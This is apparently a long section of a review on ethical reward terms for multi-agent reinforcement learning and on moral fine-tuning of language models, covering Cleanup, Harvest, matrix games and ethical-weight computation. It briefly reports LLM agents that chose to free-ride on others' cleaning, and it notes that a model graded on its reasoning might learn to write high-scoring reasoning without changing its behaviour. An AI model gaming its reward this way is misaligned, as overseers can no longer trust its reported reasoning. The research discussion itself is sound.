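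The formula applies to returns, the discounted rewards still to come, rather than to momentary rewards. In the Cleanup settings, a is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2. If the formula were applied to each step's rewards, an agent that collected an apple while its partner collected nothing would get 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. If both collected an apple at the same step, each would get 1. Two agents taking turns would therefore earn almost nothing along the way, even though they would end up perfectly equal. Returns add up the apples before comparing them, so timing matters much less. Using returns also lets the agent respond to expected inequality, whereas smoothed rewards only reflect inequality that has already happened.

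Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| What each agent learns from | Total reward per step | Equality | Runs where both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
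| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the new formula and in 3 of 10 with inequity aversion. Lowering the parameter a made agents clean more, but at very low values the work and the rewards became unequal. Lowering the parameter ρ spread both more evenly without increasing the total amount of cleaning.

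In Harvest, the formula also gave the highest total, 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the average of both rewards, 0.49 for own reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Equality was between 0.88 and 0.99 for all four. But each method was trained only once, so the ranking could be due to chance.

Cleanup is also an easier dilemma with two agents. Even when both were selfish, one cleaned in every run, because an agent whose partner doesn't clean does better by cleaning than by going without apples. In McKee and colleagues' groups of five, selfish agents earned nothing. The results for pairs may therefore not carry over to larger groups, where each agent can wait for several others to clean.

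### Waiting for someone else to do the work

The second row of the table above shows free riding, the normal outcome for selfish agents, among agents that share all their rewards. Each agent received the average of the two rewards, so it had no reason to exploit the other. Yet in all ten runs, one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples.

Averaging is the extreme case of the reward sharing described earlier. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, this means each of n agents keeps only 1/n of its own reward. Every agent then has the same combined reward, so none can gain by defecting at the group's expense. But the combined reward is the same whoever eats the apples, so the agents have no incentive to divide them equally.

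A shared reward is also harder to learn from. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments for social dilemmas, describes two difficulties. An agent cannot easily tell which of its own actions contributed to a reward that depends on everyone (the credit assignment problem), and an agent that does nothing still receives reward when its teammates do well (the lazy agent problem). For each environment, *SocialJax* therefore looks for the smallest amount of sharing that achieves at least 95% of the best collective return. This standard is looser than requiring cooperation to dominate, but researchers can test it by training agents.

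The altruistic agents in McKee and colleagues' study waited in a different way. They worked hard but avoided collecting the reward. Collective return does not reveal the problem in either case, because it is the same however the group divides the apples.

### The same payoffs under each term

In this example, three agents earn 8, 2 and 2 in one round. The table shows the result of applying each term to these payoffs, using the average payoff of the other two agents where a formula needs one. The settings are α = 0.5 for the weighted average; α = 5 and β = 0.05 for inequity aversion; a 45° target and w = 0.2 (in radians) for social value orientation; and a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 for altruism and fairness.

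| Term | Agent that earned 8 | Agents that earned 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 5 | 3.5 |
| Inequity aversion | 7.7 | −13 |
| Social value orientation | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Altruism and fairness | 3.2 | 3.4 |

If the agents divided the same total equally, each would get a reward of 4 under every term. Only the altruism-and-fairness term would make the richest agent prefer the equal division. Most of that preference comes from the low weight on its own payoff, since with ρ at 1 its reward under the unequal division would be 3.8 instead of 3.2.

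The terms also differ in how they treat the destruction of wealth. If the richest agent's payoff fell from 8 to 2, every agent's reward would be 2 under every term. For the two poorer agents, that would be a loss under the weighted average and under altruism and fairness, a gain of 15 under inequity aversion, and a slight gain under social value orientation with an equality target. The last two terms can therefore reward an agent for harming someone who is better off, even when nobody else benefits. This incentive motivated the fines that protected the apples in Harvest, but it does damage when the richer agent has done nothing wrong.

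### When agents are not alike

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested agents that earn unequal rewards for the same behavior. They ran Harvest with ten agents, of which five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. In this version, the beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the apples. With an equality target, the low-reward agents kept playing but fired mainly at the high-reward agents, which narrowed the reward gap.

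Their correction compares each agent's reward with its own past rewards. It rescales the agent's smoothed reward so that 0 is the lowest value so far in the episode and 1 is the highest, then computes the social term from the rescaled values. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, they serve one year and six years, which looks very unequal, but after rescaling both score 0.67.

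Demir and colleagues also multiply the social term by a number chosen for each agent type, so that agents with more influence carry more responsibility, and they limit what agents know about one another. With all three changes, low-reward agents no longer singled out high-reward ones, and both types cooperated more. *Fairness over Equality* reports ten training runs per method in its appendix, with 95% confidence intervals. These results are good evidence that the original terms fail, which fits the arithmetic above. However, the experiments compare only the full package with the original terms, so they do not show which change caused the improvement. The multipliers also gave the new versions extra settings to tune.

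### When agents cannot see one another's rewards

All four prosocial terms take the other agents' rewards as an input. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's smoothed reward at every step, although each agent could see only a small part of the map.

Agents that see only their own rewards may not notice how much those rewards depend on others. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents run by language models played repeated trials of a Cleanup variant and kept notes from one trial to the next. They cleaned actively at first, but after successful trials some wrote that they could leave the cleaning to others and focus on harvesting. Fewer and fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. These agents had no ethical reward term, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't test whether such a term would fix it.

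In Demir and colleagues' solution, each agent learns the rescaled rewards of the agents it can see and those agents' latest information about others further away. The agents cooperated without a central source of information, but the method still relies on them to report their rewards honestly.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) removes the reports, so each agent has to estimate how the others are doing. Some preferences still worked without them. In Commons Harvest, a variant of Harvest, agents using one version of the method collected 646 apples, against 187 for a standard learner with no ethical term. Agents using the same version collected about 1,280 in Cleanup. With another version they collected about 1,900 there, but the poorest agent ended up with nothing.

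Inequity-averse agents performed poorly in both games. In Cleanup, they earned nothing without memory and about 400 apples with it, and in Commons Harvest they did no better than the standard learner. The agents estimated individual rewards accurately, with an average error of 0.01 even among those that earned almost nothing. But an agent that sees only part of the map cannot reliably value a position with a different view, so the agents misjudged how well off each one was overall and reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

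## How do agents behave when they are rewarded for following a moral rule or principle?

Some researchers try to write a reward for each ethical theory. Some of these rewards are rule-based terms, and others are prosocial terms with philosophical names.

### Moral theories as reward functions

Tennant and colleagues drew on three traditions for the matrix-game experiments described earlier. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total well-being it produces, deontological ethics judges it by whether it obeys a norm, and virtue ethics asks agents to act on virtues such as fairness or care. The table gives the formulas for the four moral agents introduced earlier, a fifth that mixes two virtues, and the selfish agent:

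| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (gap between the two payoffs) / (sum of the two payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | β × equality reward + (1 − β) × kindness reward |

For the mixed agent, they rescaled the kindness reward to lie between 0 and 1 and set β to 0.5. Every pairing of the six agents played three games. In this table, the defector's payoff comes first when only one agent defects:

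| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| One defects | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Q-learners started with all estimates at zero and used a learning rate of 0.01. They acted completely at random at first, and the share of random actions fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

### What each pair learned

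In the Prisoner's Dilemma, four of the moral agents (utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed) never defected against any opponent. These are the "cooperators" in the table, which shows the outcome at the end of training.

| Pair | Outcome over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Two cooperators | Mutual cooperation in every run |
| Selfish and cooperator | The selfish agent exploits the cooperator in every run |
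| Selfish and selfish | Mutual defection in every run |
| Selfish and equality | Mutual defection in every run |
| Equality and equality | Mutual defection in 50% of runs |
| Equality and cooperator | The equality agent exploits the cooperator in 15–20% of runs |

The payoffs explain most of this behavior. Cooperation is dominant for the kindness agent, as explained earlier. It is also dominant for the utilitarian agent in all three games, because cooperating always raises the total payoff. If the rescaled kindness reward is 1, the mixed agent gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.5 for defecting, and defecting becomes its better reply once β, the weight on equality, exceeds 0.625. This fits Tennant and colleagues' finding that the mixed agent becomes defensive only when equality has a very high weight.

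The deontological agent's rule allowed it to defect forever against a partner that always defects, yet it kept cooperating and the selfish agent exploited it every time. This is probably because of how the program breaks ties between actions with equal estimated value. Cooperating always earns zero, as does defecting after the partner has defected, so under the Q-learning formula both estimates stay at their starting value of zero. An agent that copied its partner's last move would have earned the same moral reward and been harder to exploit.

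The equality agent gets a reward of 1 whether both agents cooperate or both defect, so it has no reason to prefer payoffs of 3 each to 2 each. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two equality agents ended in mutual defection in 40% of runs, even though that outcome gives both the lowest payoff in the game. Tennant and colleagues attribute the agent's defections to unfinished learning and report that it slowly moved to full cooperation in longer runs. In the main experiments, the equality reward produced less equality than the utilitarian, deontological or kindness rewards did.

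The selfish agents may not have finished learning either. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent earns 5 instead of 4 by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. The selfish agent exploited the cooperators in 56–57% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and in up to 43% in the Stag Hunt, so it often missed the better action in both games. Early in training it has little reason to prefer either action, because both earn 3 on average against a random partner in either game. The selfish agents' mutual cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma is therefore weak evidence that they cooperate when the fear of exploitation is gone.

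Four of the five moral rewards led to the same behaviour, so these games cannot show how the theories differ in practice, but they do show that unconditional cooperation is easy to exploit. A 2024 study by the same researchers put the agents in larger mixed populations.

### Several principles in one agent

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, argue that any single principle can give unintuitive results. Maximising total well-being, for example, can mean treating a minority unfairly. Their method, PriENE, checks three quantities before and after each action:

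- **Utilitarianism:** the total well-being of all agents, which should rise.
- **Maximin:** the well-being of the worst-off agent, which should rise.
- **Egalitarianism:** the sum of each agent's distance from the average, which should fall.

Each principle produces a signal, called a sanction, for whether its quantity improved, worsened or stayed the same. The agent averages the three sanctions and adds the result to its individual reward, which Woodgate and Ajmeri treat as a fourth principle, egoism. Suppose a sanction is +1 for an improvement, −1 for a decline and 0 for no change. If an agent gives a berry to the poorest agent, and this leaves the total unchanged, raises the minimum and reduces inequality, the average is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

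These sanctions depend only on the direction of a change, not its size. If the worst-off agent loses three units in one step and regains one unit in each of the next three, the maximin sanctions add up to +2, although nobody is better off than before. The litter bonus described earlier has the same weakness, which a potential-based reward would avoid. Woodgate and Ajmeri do not report whether any agent exploited it.

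They tested the method in a grid world where each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another, and an episode lasts 200 steps unless all of them die first. In each of five societies, every agent followed the same principle or combination. The averages were:

| Society | Inequality (Gini) | Poorest agent | Total | Episode length |
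|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The PriENE society, whose agents combined the principles, had less inequality than the egalitarian society, a better-off poorest agent than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian society. These results seem surprising, because the combination met each principle's goal better than the principle did alone. But the poorest agent did best in the egalitarian society, and the total was highest in the maximin society.

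The evidence for these rankings is weak. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report only averages, with no significance tests, measure of spread or number of training runs. PriENE's lead is 0.01 on inequality and 2% on the total, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Longer survival also raises the total, since agents have more time to gather. Dividing the average total by the average episode length gives 0.77 per step for the utilitarian society and 0.74 for PriENE, so the utilitarian agents may have done better at their own goal while alive. The most substantial gap is in the poorest agent's result, 2.81 against 2.09 for maximin.

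### Rewarding an agent's own contribution

PriENE's sanctions depend on what happens to the whole society, which brings back the credit assignment problem. A difference reward is meant to isolate each agent's contribution:

difference reward = score of the group − score the group would have without this agent

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, rewarded agents for following moral principles in a simulated neighbourhood that shares energy from a small hydroelectric plant. The agents are households, offices and a school, and each decides how much energy to consume, store, buy and sell. One reward is higher when an agent reduces the group's over-consumption, and another is higher when it improves equity. Equity is one minus the Hoover index of the agents' comfort, where comfort measures how well each agent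 meets its energy needs. The Hoover index is the share of total comfort that would have to be redistributed to make all agents equal.

If four agents have comforts of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 2.4, the average is 0.6, and the distances from the average add up to 0.6. The Hoover index is half the summed distances divided by the total, or 0.125, so equity is 0.875. Without the first agent, the other three are equal and equity is 1. The first agent's reward is the difference, 0.875 − 1 = −0.125. If it consumed less and everyone ended up at 0.6, its reward would rise to 0.

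The same formula can penalise the victim of an unequal division. With comforts of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the agent with 0.2 gets −0.15 and each of the others gets about +0.04. The formula removes an agent's comfort from the list and leaves the others unchanged, without calculating how much energy the neighbours would have had if that agent had not acted. The penalty is a sensible incentive if the agent could have taken more, but misplaced if its neighbours left too little.

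Each reward is also easy to satisfy on its own. Chaput and colleagues point out that agents can avoid over-consumption by consuming nothing, so they also tested a reward equal to 0.8 times the over-consumption reward plus 0.2 times the agent's own comfort. This is equivalent to an ethical weight of 4.

### Changing the reward during training

Chaput and colleagues wanted agents that could adapt when a society's moral standards change. An ordinary Q-learning table has one row for each situation and one column for each action, which is impractical when an agent observes 11 continuous numbers and chooses six more as its action. Their algorithm, QSOM, groups similar observations and similar actions with self-organising maps, which are grids of representative points that move towards the data. A variant, QDSOM, uses maps that respond faster to sudden changes. Both algorithms keep learning and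 exploring at a constant rate.

In the harder of two adaptation tests, the reward covered only over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps. It was then the average of over-consumption and equity until step 6,000, after which the average also included comfort. The researchers compared their algorithms with two standard ones, DDPG and MADDPG. MADDPG shares data between agents during training. They ran each algorithm ten times in each setting and scored a run by its average group reward per step, where 1 is about the best possible.

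| Energy needs and group size | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pattern, 26 agents | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Daily pattern, 100 agents | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Yearly pattern, 26 agents | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Yearly pattern, 100 agents | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM scored significantly higher than DDPG in all four settings (Wilcoxon test, p < 0.001). This is good evidence that QSOM gets more reward under a changing reward function in this environment, but weaker evidence that it adapts. The score is an average over the whole run, so it doesn't show how quickly agents recover after a change. The first change may not require new behaviour, because agents that all consume nothing are also perfectly equal. Adding comfort to the reward at step 6,000 does create a conflict, but the comparison doesn't include agents that stop learning before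 the change, so we can't tell how much the later learning contributes. Chaput and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one environment.

### Moral rewards for language models

Unlike the agents described so far, which began with no knowledge of the world, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. Researchers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

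The prompt contained the payoff table, the previous round, and an instruction to choose the move that would earn the most points. The moves were labelled "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not rely on text about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted the model towards answers that earned more reward. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five random seeds for each reward. The opponent was either a second model in training or tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move.

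The rewards were the game's payoff, the sum of both payoffs (utilitarian), a penalty of 3 for defecting after the opponent had cooperated (deontological), and the game's payoff with that penalty added. An answer that was not a legal move cost 6. Against tit-for-tat, the models learned the following:

- **Game payoff.** The model learned to defect. Constant defection earns 4 once and then 1 per round against tit-for-tat, while constant cooperation earns 3, so the model seems to have learned which move wins the current round but not how the opponent will respond.
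- **Utilitarian.** The model learned to cooperate.
- **Deontological.** The model almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, which the penalty does not require.
- **Game payoff with penalty.** The model cooperated and defected about equally often but avoided breaking the rule. This fits the payoffs of a single round, where the penalty makes cooperating the better move after the opponent has cooperated and leaves defecting the better move otherwise.

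Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game's payoff for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward. The models partly unlearned their selfish play during the second half of training, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained only on moral rewards. About one in six early runs failed because the model never produced a legal move, and the averages exclude those runs.

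### Does the training carry over to other games?

The fine-tuned models then played four other games against a random opponent, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological model followed its rule in all four. It mostly defected after its opponent defected, whereas the deontological Q-learner of 2023 cooperated even then. The rule allows both responses, so the difference must come from something other than the penalty.

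The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, even where defecting would have produced a higher total payoff. In one game, mutual "cooperation" gives each player 1, mutual "defection" gives each 4, and mismatched moves give nothing. Against a random opponent, the players' combined payoff averages 4 if the model defects and 1 if it cooperates. The model had learned to cooperate instead of learning to maximise the total.

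The deontological rule has an advantage in this test because it does not depend on payoffs. A model can follow it in every game by copying its opponent's last move, without using the payoff table. The good transfer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned a general moral principle.

Further tests suggest that the models relied partly on labels and on positions in the payoff table. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the selfish model appeared highly moral and the morally trained models appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the table had a similar effect. When the researchers described a comparable dilemma in everyday language, such as whether to clean a shared flat or wait for a flatmate to do it, the models chose more randomly, though the morally trained ones still leaned towards cooperation.

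*MoralReason* (2025), a study that trains language models on moral reasoning, also argues that the test games are too similar to the training game to show that the learned behaviour generalises. It adds that rewarding only the final move makes it hard to tell how the model reached its decision.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested models beyond matrix games. Singh trained three larger models on the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Each morally trained model received the game's payoff plus an ethical term with a weight of 0.5. This term was based on either the model's action, as in Tennant and colleagues' work, or another language model's grade of its written reasoning. Singh tested the models on 200 yes-or-no questions from the ETHICS benchmark and 30 short scenarios about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing. A lower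 scenario score means more ethical choices.

| Model and test | Before training | Action term | Reasoning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B, ETHICS accuracy | 78.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-2 27B, scenario score | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2 9B, scenario score | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ETHICS accuracy | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, scenario score | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

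The clearest change was in the largest model, which lost 11.5 points on ETHICS. Nearly all its answers were still readable, so the loss came from changes in its moral judgments. A model that Singh trained only on the game's payoff scored 77.5%, so playing the game was not enough to cause the loss. The scenario scores changed only slightly and in different directions, and with 30 scenarios they do not show that moral training in a game improves ordinary moral choices. The largest model became more resistant to prompts that pushed it towards unethical choices, though one type of prompt still had a considerable effect.

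Singh also notes that a model trained on scores for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing what it does. Singh had not checked the grading model against human moral judgments.

### Training by example is a different method

Some studies seek similar behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no moral reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses selfish and moral utility functions to calculate the best choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then trains GPT-4o to reproduce them. This is close to the reward approach, but the model never learns from the consequences of its own moves.

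Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on cooperative arguments written by a larger one. They call this model a "seed agent" because it spreads cooperation to its teammates. In a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, five agents discuss each move and then vote. Replacing one of five untrained agents with a seed agent raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios outside the training set. When the seed agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38%.

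In a trading simulation not used in training, agents using the trained model completed a trade in 91.5% of interactions, compared with 21.6% for agents using the untrained model. The trained model ran all 100 agents in its test, so the test does not show that one agent can influence a large population. These results suggest that cooperative behaviour can transfer to new settings, but they are not evidence about ethical reward terms.

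### Are these rewards caricatures of ethical theories?

A philosopher could object that a penalty of 5 for one kind of defection has little to do with Kant's ethics. The deontological agent minimises its discounted penalties, so in principle it would break the rule now to avoid several violations later, which many deontologists would reject. Likewise, the kindness agent earns its bonus even when its cooperation only helps a partner that exploits it.

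Tennant and colleagues accept that their agents implement very simplified forms of ethics, but argue that the rewards represent key features of each theory and give researchers a starting point for more complex agents, including ones that must follow regulations or codes of practice. They also acknowledge that they chose norms that favour cooperation, and that a norm such as punishing defectors might produce quite different behaviour.

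In their language-model paper, Tennant and colleagues add that an explicit reward can be inspected. The usual training on human preferences leaves a model's values implicit in thousands of comparisons between answers. Anyone who thinks the deontological penalty is too crude can see exactly what it punishes and propose another. They also acknowledge the drawback that a designer has to specify such a reward for each environment, whereas people can compare written answers on any subject.

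Single principles are narrow, so Woodgate and Ajmeri combine several. They suggest alternatives to averaging, such as penalising an action if any one principle counts against it. This would prevent a gain under one principle from outweighing a loss under another, but each principle would still be a simple formula.

These replies justify the experiments as studies of particular incentives, but not as tests of the moral theories themselves. For instance, the selfish agent exploited the deontological agent, whose own rule allowed it to defect in return, so the result is no evidence that deontological ethics leaves people defenceless.

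## How large should the ethical weight be?

Outside matrix games, designers usually tune the ethical weight by hand, though they could also estimate it from data on human guilt. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) show how to compute the weight instead. They define the ethical embedding problem as finding a weight at which behaving ethically is each agent's best choice in the combined game. They look for the smallest such weight because a larger one can make agents neglect their own task.

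### Ethical and best-ethical equilibria

Their ethical term has two parts. The normative part penalises an agent for breaking a moral requirement, and the evaluative part rewards it for good acts that nobody is obliged to perform. Every agent gets the same penalty or reward for the same act.

An agent's policy is ethical if, given what the others do, it earns the highest possible return on both parts. It is best-ethical if it also earns the highest individual return that any ethical policy can. Ethics therefore has absolute priority, and the agent's own task only decides between policies that are equally ethical. Two kinds of equilibrium follow:

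- **Ethical equilibrium:** every agent's policy is ethical, given the policies of the others.
- **Best-ethical equilibrium:** every agent's policy is best-ethical, given the policies of the others.

Suppose the ethical term in the prisoner's dilemma is −1 for every defection. Cooperating is then the only ethical policy, so mutual cooperation is the only best-ethical equilibrium. As calculated earlier, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the combined game when the weight reaches 2.

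"Best" means best only by the stated ethical term. If that term penalises only betrayal, mutual defection is also a best-ethical equilibrium, because defecting against a defector breaks no rule and earns more than cooperating.

### What the guarantee requires

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists if every agent has a policy that is best-ethical whatever the others do. The argument resembles the earlier threshold calculations. Compared with this policy, an unethical one may gain individual return, but it loses ethical return. The weight must exceed the ratio of the two:

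individual return gained / ethical return lost

A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so these ratios have a maximum, and any weight above it makes ethical behaviour dominant. A large enough weight always favours the policies with the highest ethical return, so a weighted sum can find them even though it can miss other policies on the trade-off frontier.

To compute the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first find each agent's best-ethical policy. They then hold all agents but one to these policies, find the smallest weight that makes the remaining agent behave ethically, and repeat this for every agent. They use the largest of these weights for all agents. They could give agents separate weights, but they consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good act.

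This calculation only considers agents whose partners already behave ethically, so it also requires that the temptation to misbehave be greatest in that situation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a child drowning in a pond. One rescuer is enough, so each bystander has the least reason to act when somebody else will.

The prisoner's dilemma above meets the condition, but the version with the reversed thresholds does not, because an agent there gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector. With a penalty on every defection, cooperation becomes dominant only at a weight of 2, but the method would return 1, at which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

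The guarantee also assumes that agents learn optimal policies and that the ethical term is specified correctly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a given game has the required dominant policies is an open problem.

### The Ethical Gathering Game

They tested the method on a variant of Gathering, the apple-collecting game described earlier. Agents need a minimum number of apples to survive, and some are better at collecting them than others. A shared donation box lets agents give apples away or take them. The rewards are:

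| Event | Individual reward | Ethical term |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting an apple from the ground | +1 | 0 |
| Each step below the survival threshold | −1 | 0 |
| Donating a surplus apple | −1 | +0.7 |
| Taking from the box without need | 0 | −1 |

A donation therefore has a net reward of 0.7w − 1, where w is the ethical weight, which is positive only when w is above about 1.43. The weight may need to be even higher because an agent cannot collect apples while donating.

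In the small version, two agents on a 4-by-3 grid need 10 apples each, and the more efficient agent gets the apple whenever both reach for the same one. The computed weights were 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9 for boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples. With the 5-apple box, the more efficient agent needed a weight of only 1.6, but the weight for both was 2.6 because the less efficient agent needed that much.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained independent Q-learners on the combined reward and ran 50 simulations per environment. Both agents survived in every simulation, compared with 40% of simulations when they learned from individual reward alone. The Gini coefficient of their final apple counts fell from 0.6 to between 0.08 and 0.28, and was lowest with the largest box. The simulations measure how the trained agents behave, but the researchers do not report repeated training runs. They present the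 experiment as an illustration of the theory.

Other agents received the two rewards separately and ranked one above the other. When the agents put ethics first, both survived, but the efficient one ended with about five fewer apples than under the combined reward. When they put their own task first, the weaker one did not survive. A designer who cannot control how other people's agents rank their goals therefore has a reason to build the priority of ethics into the reward.

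### Can an agent profit by donating the same apple repeatedly?

The rules of the small game keep an agent from exploiting the donation bonus by giving an apple away, taking it back and donating it again. An agent with 11 apples gets 0.7w − 1 for donating one, which leaves it with 10. Taking the apple back then brings a penalty of w, because the penalty applies to any agent with 10 or more. The two steps together lose 0.3w + 1, so a higher weight increases the loss. The agent still loses reward when the later penalty is discounted at the γ of 0.8 used here, since 0.8w is more than 0.7w.

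An agent with fewer than 10 apples can take from the box without penalty, but it earns no bonus for donating until it has 11. To get from 10 to 11, it must either collect an apple from the ground or take one from the box and incur the penalty.

This protection depends on the bonus not applying at exactly 10 apples. If it did, an agent could donate one, spend a step below the threshold and take the apple back without penalty. With γ at 0.8, the cycle would yield a reward of 0.7w − 1.8, which is positive for any w above about 2.57. The weight computed for the 5-apple box was 2.6, so the reward would be slightly positive at that weight.

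### Searching for the weight by training

The exact method cannot handle large games. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replace the exact calculations with deep reinforcement learning in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*. Their version of the game has five agents, a 15-apple box, a survival threshold of 40 apples and more than 10⁶⁴ states. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient agents in 15%. Two of the five agents are efficient in the "minority" environment, and four in the "majority" environment.

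The method has three steps:

1. **Learn a reference policy.** The agents train with an algorithm that maximises ethical return first and improves individual return only where this does not reduce ethical return. The result shows how much ethical return is achievable.
2. **Test a weight.** New agents train on the combined reward with a candidate weight. The weight passes if their total ethical return is within 4.0 of the reference total.
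3. **Narrow the range.** The search starts with weights from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. After a pass it keeps the lower half of the range, and after a failure the upper half. It stops when the range is no wider than 0.2.

Each search took six tests, with one training run per test. The final ranges, 2.34 to 2.5 and 1.56 to 1.72, imply this sequence:

| Test | Minority environment | Majority environment |
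|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 passes | 5 passes |
| 2 | 2.5 passes | 2.5 passes |
| 3 | 1.25 fails | 1.25 fails |
| 4 | 1.875 fails | 1.875 passes |
| 5 | 2.1875 fails | 1.5625 fails |
| 6 | 2.34375 fails | 1.71875 passes |

The chosen weights were therefore 2.5 and about 1.72. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report using 420 million training steps per environment, but the parts they list add up to about 500 million. Each of the six search runs took about 70 million steps, and learning the reference policies took another 80 million.

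They then trained new agents at the chosen weights. During the search, a shared network that received every agent's observations had guided the training, but the new agents learned independently. The results are averages over 2,000 evaluation episodes. An episode counts towards the survival rate only if all five agents reach the threshold.

| | Minority environment | Majority environment |
|---|---|---|
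| Survival, no ethical term | 10% | 66% |
| Survival, reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| Survival, combined reward | 100% | 98% |
| Total ethical return, reference policy | 40.18 | 29.05 |
| Total ethical return, combined reward | 37.77 | 29.25 |
| Return per inefficient agent, reference policy | −7.82 | −7.93 |
| Return per inefficient agent, combined reward | −9.79 | −18.10 |

The ethical term clearly changed behaviour, and the survival rates almost match those of the reference policy. But the last two rows show that the one inefficient agent in the majority environment had a much lower individual return than under the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the others. The inefficient agent still survived in nearly every episode, so it probably reached 40 apples later and received the penalty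 for being below the threshold for longer.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that the new policies earn better individual returns than the reference policy. This is true of the efficient agents on average, but the total over all five agents fell from 67.2 to 60.4 in the majority environment and from 29.1 to 24.0 in the minority one. The test in step 2 could not have detected this drop because it measures only ethical return. It also adds up the ethical returns of all agents, so one agent can fall short if another makes up the difference.

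### How far can the search be trusted?

Finding the threshold by repeatedly halving the range works only if every weight above the threshold passes. This is true for a single agent that learns perfectly. If one policy is best at a weight of 2 and another is best at 3, the second cannot have the lower ethical return, because raising the weight favors the policy with the higher ethical return. This proof fails with several agents, because changing the weight also changes what the other agents do, and the combined game may have several equilibria with different ethical returns.

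Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can rule this out because they assume that ethical behaviour is dominant at every sufficiently large weight. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume directly that the weights divide into a range that fails and a range that works. In their experiments, weights of 5 and above reduced individual return and barely raised ethical return. These results are consistent with the assumption, but the experiments cover little of the range and do not test the upper limit of 10.

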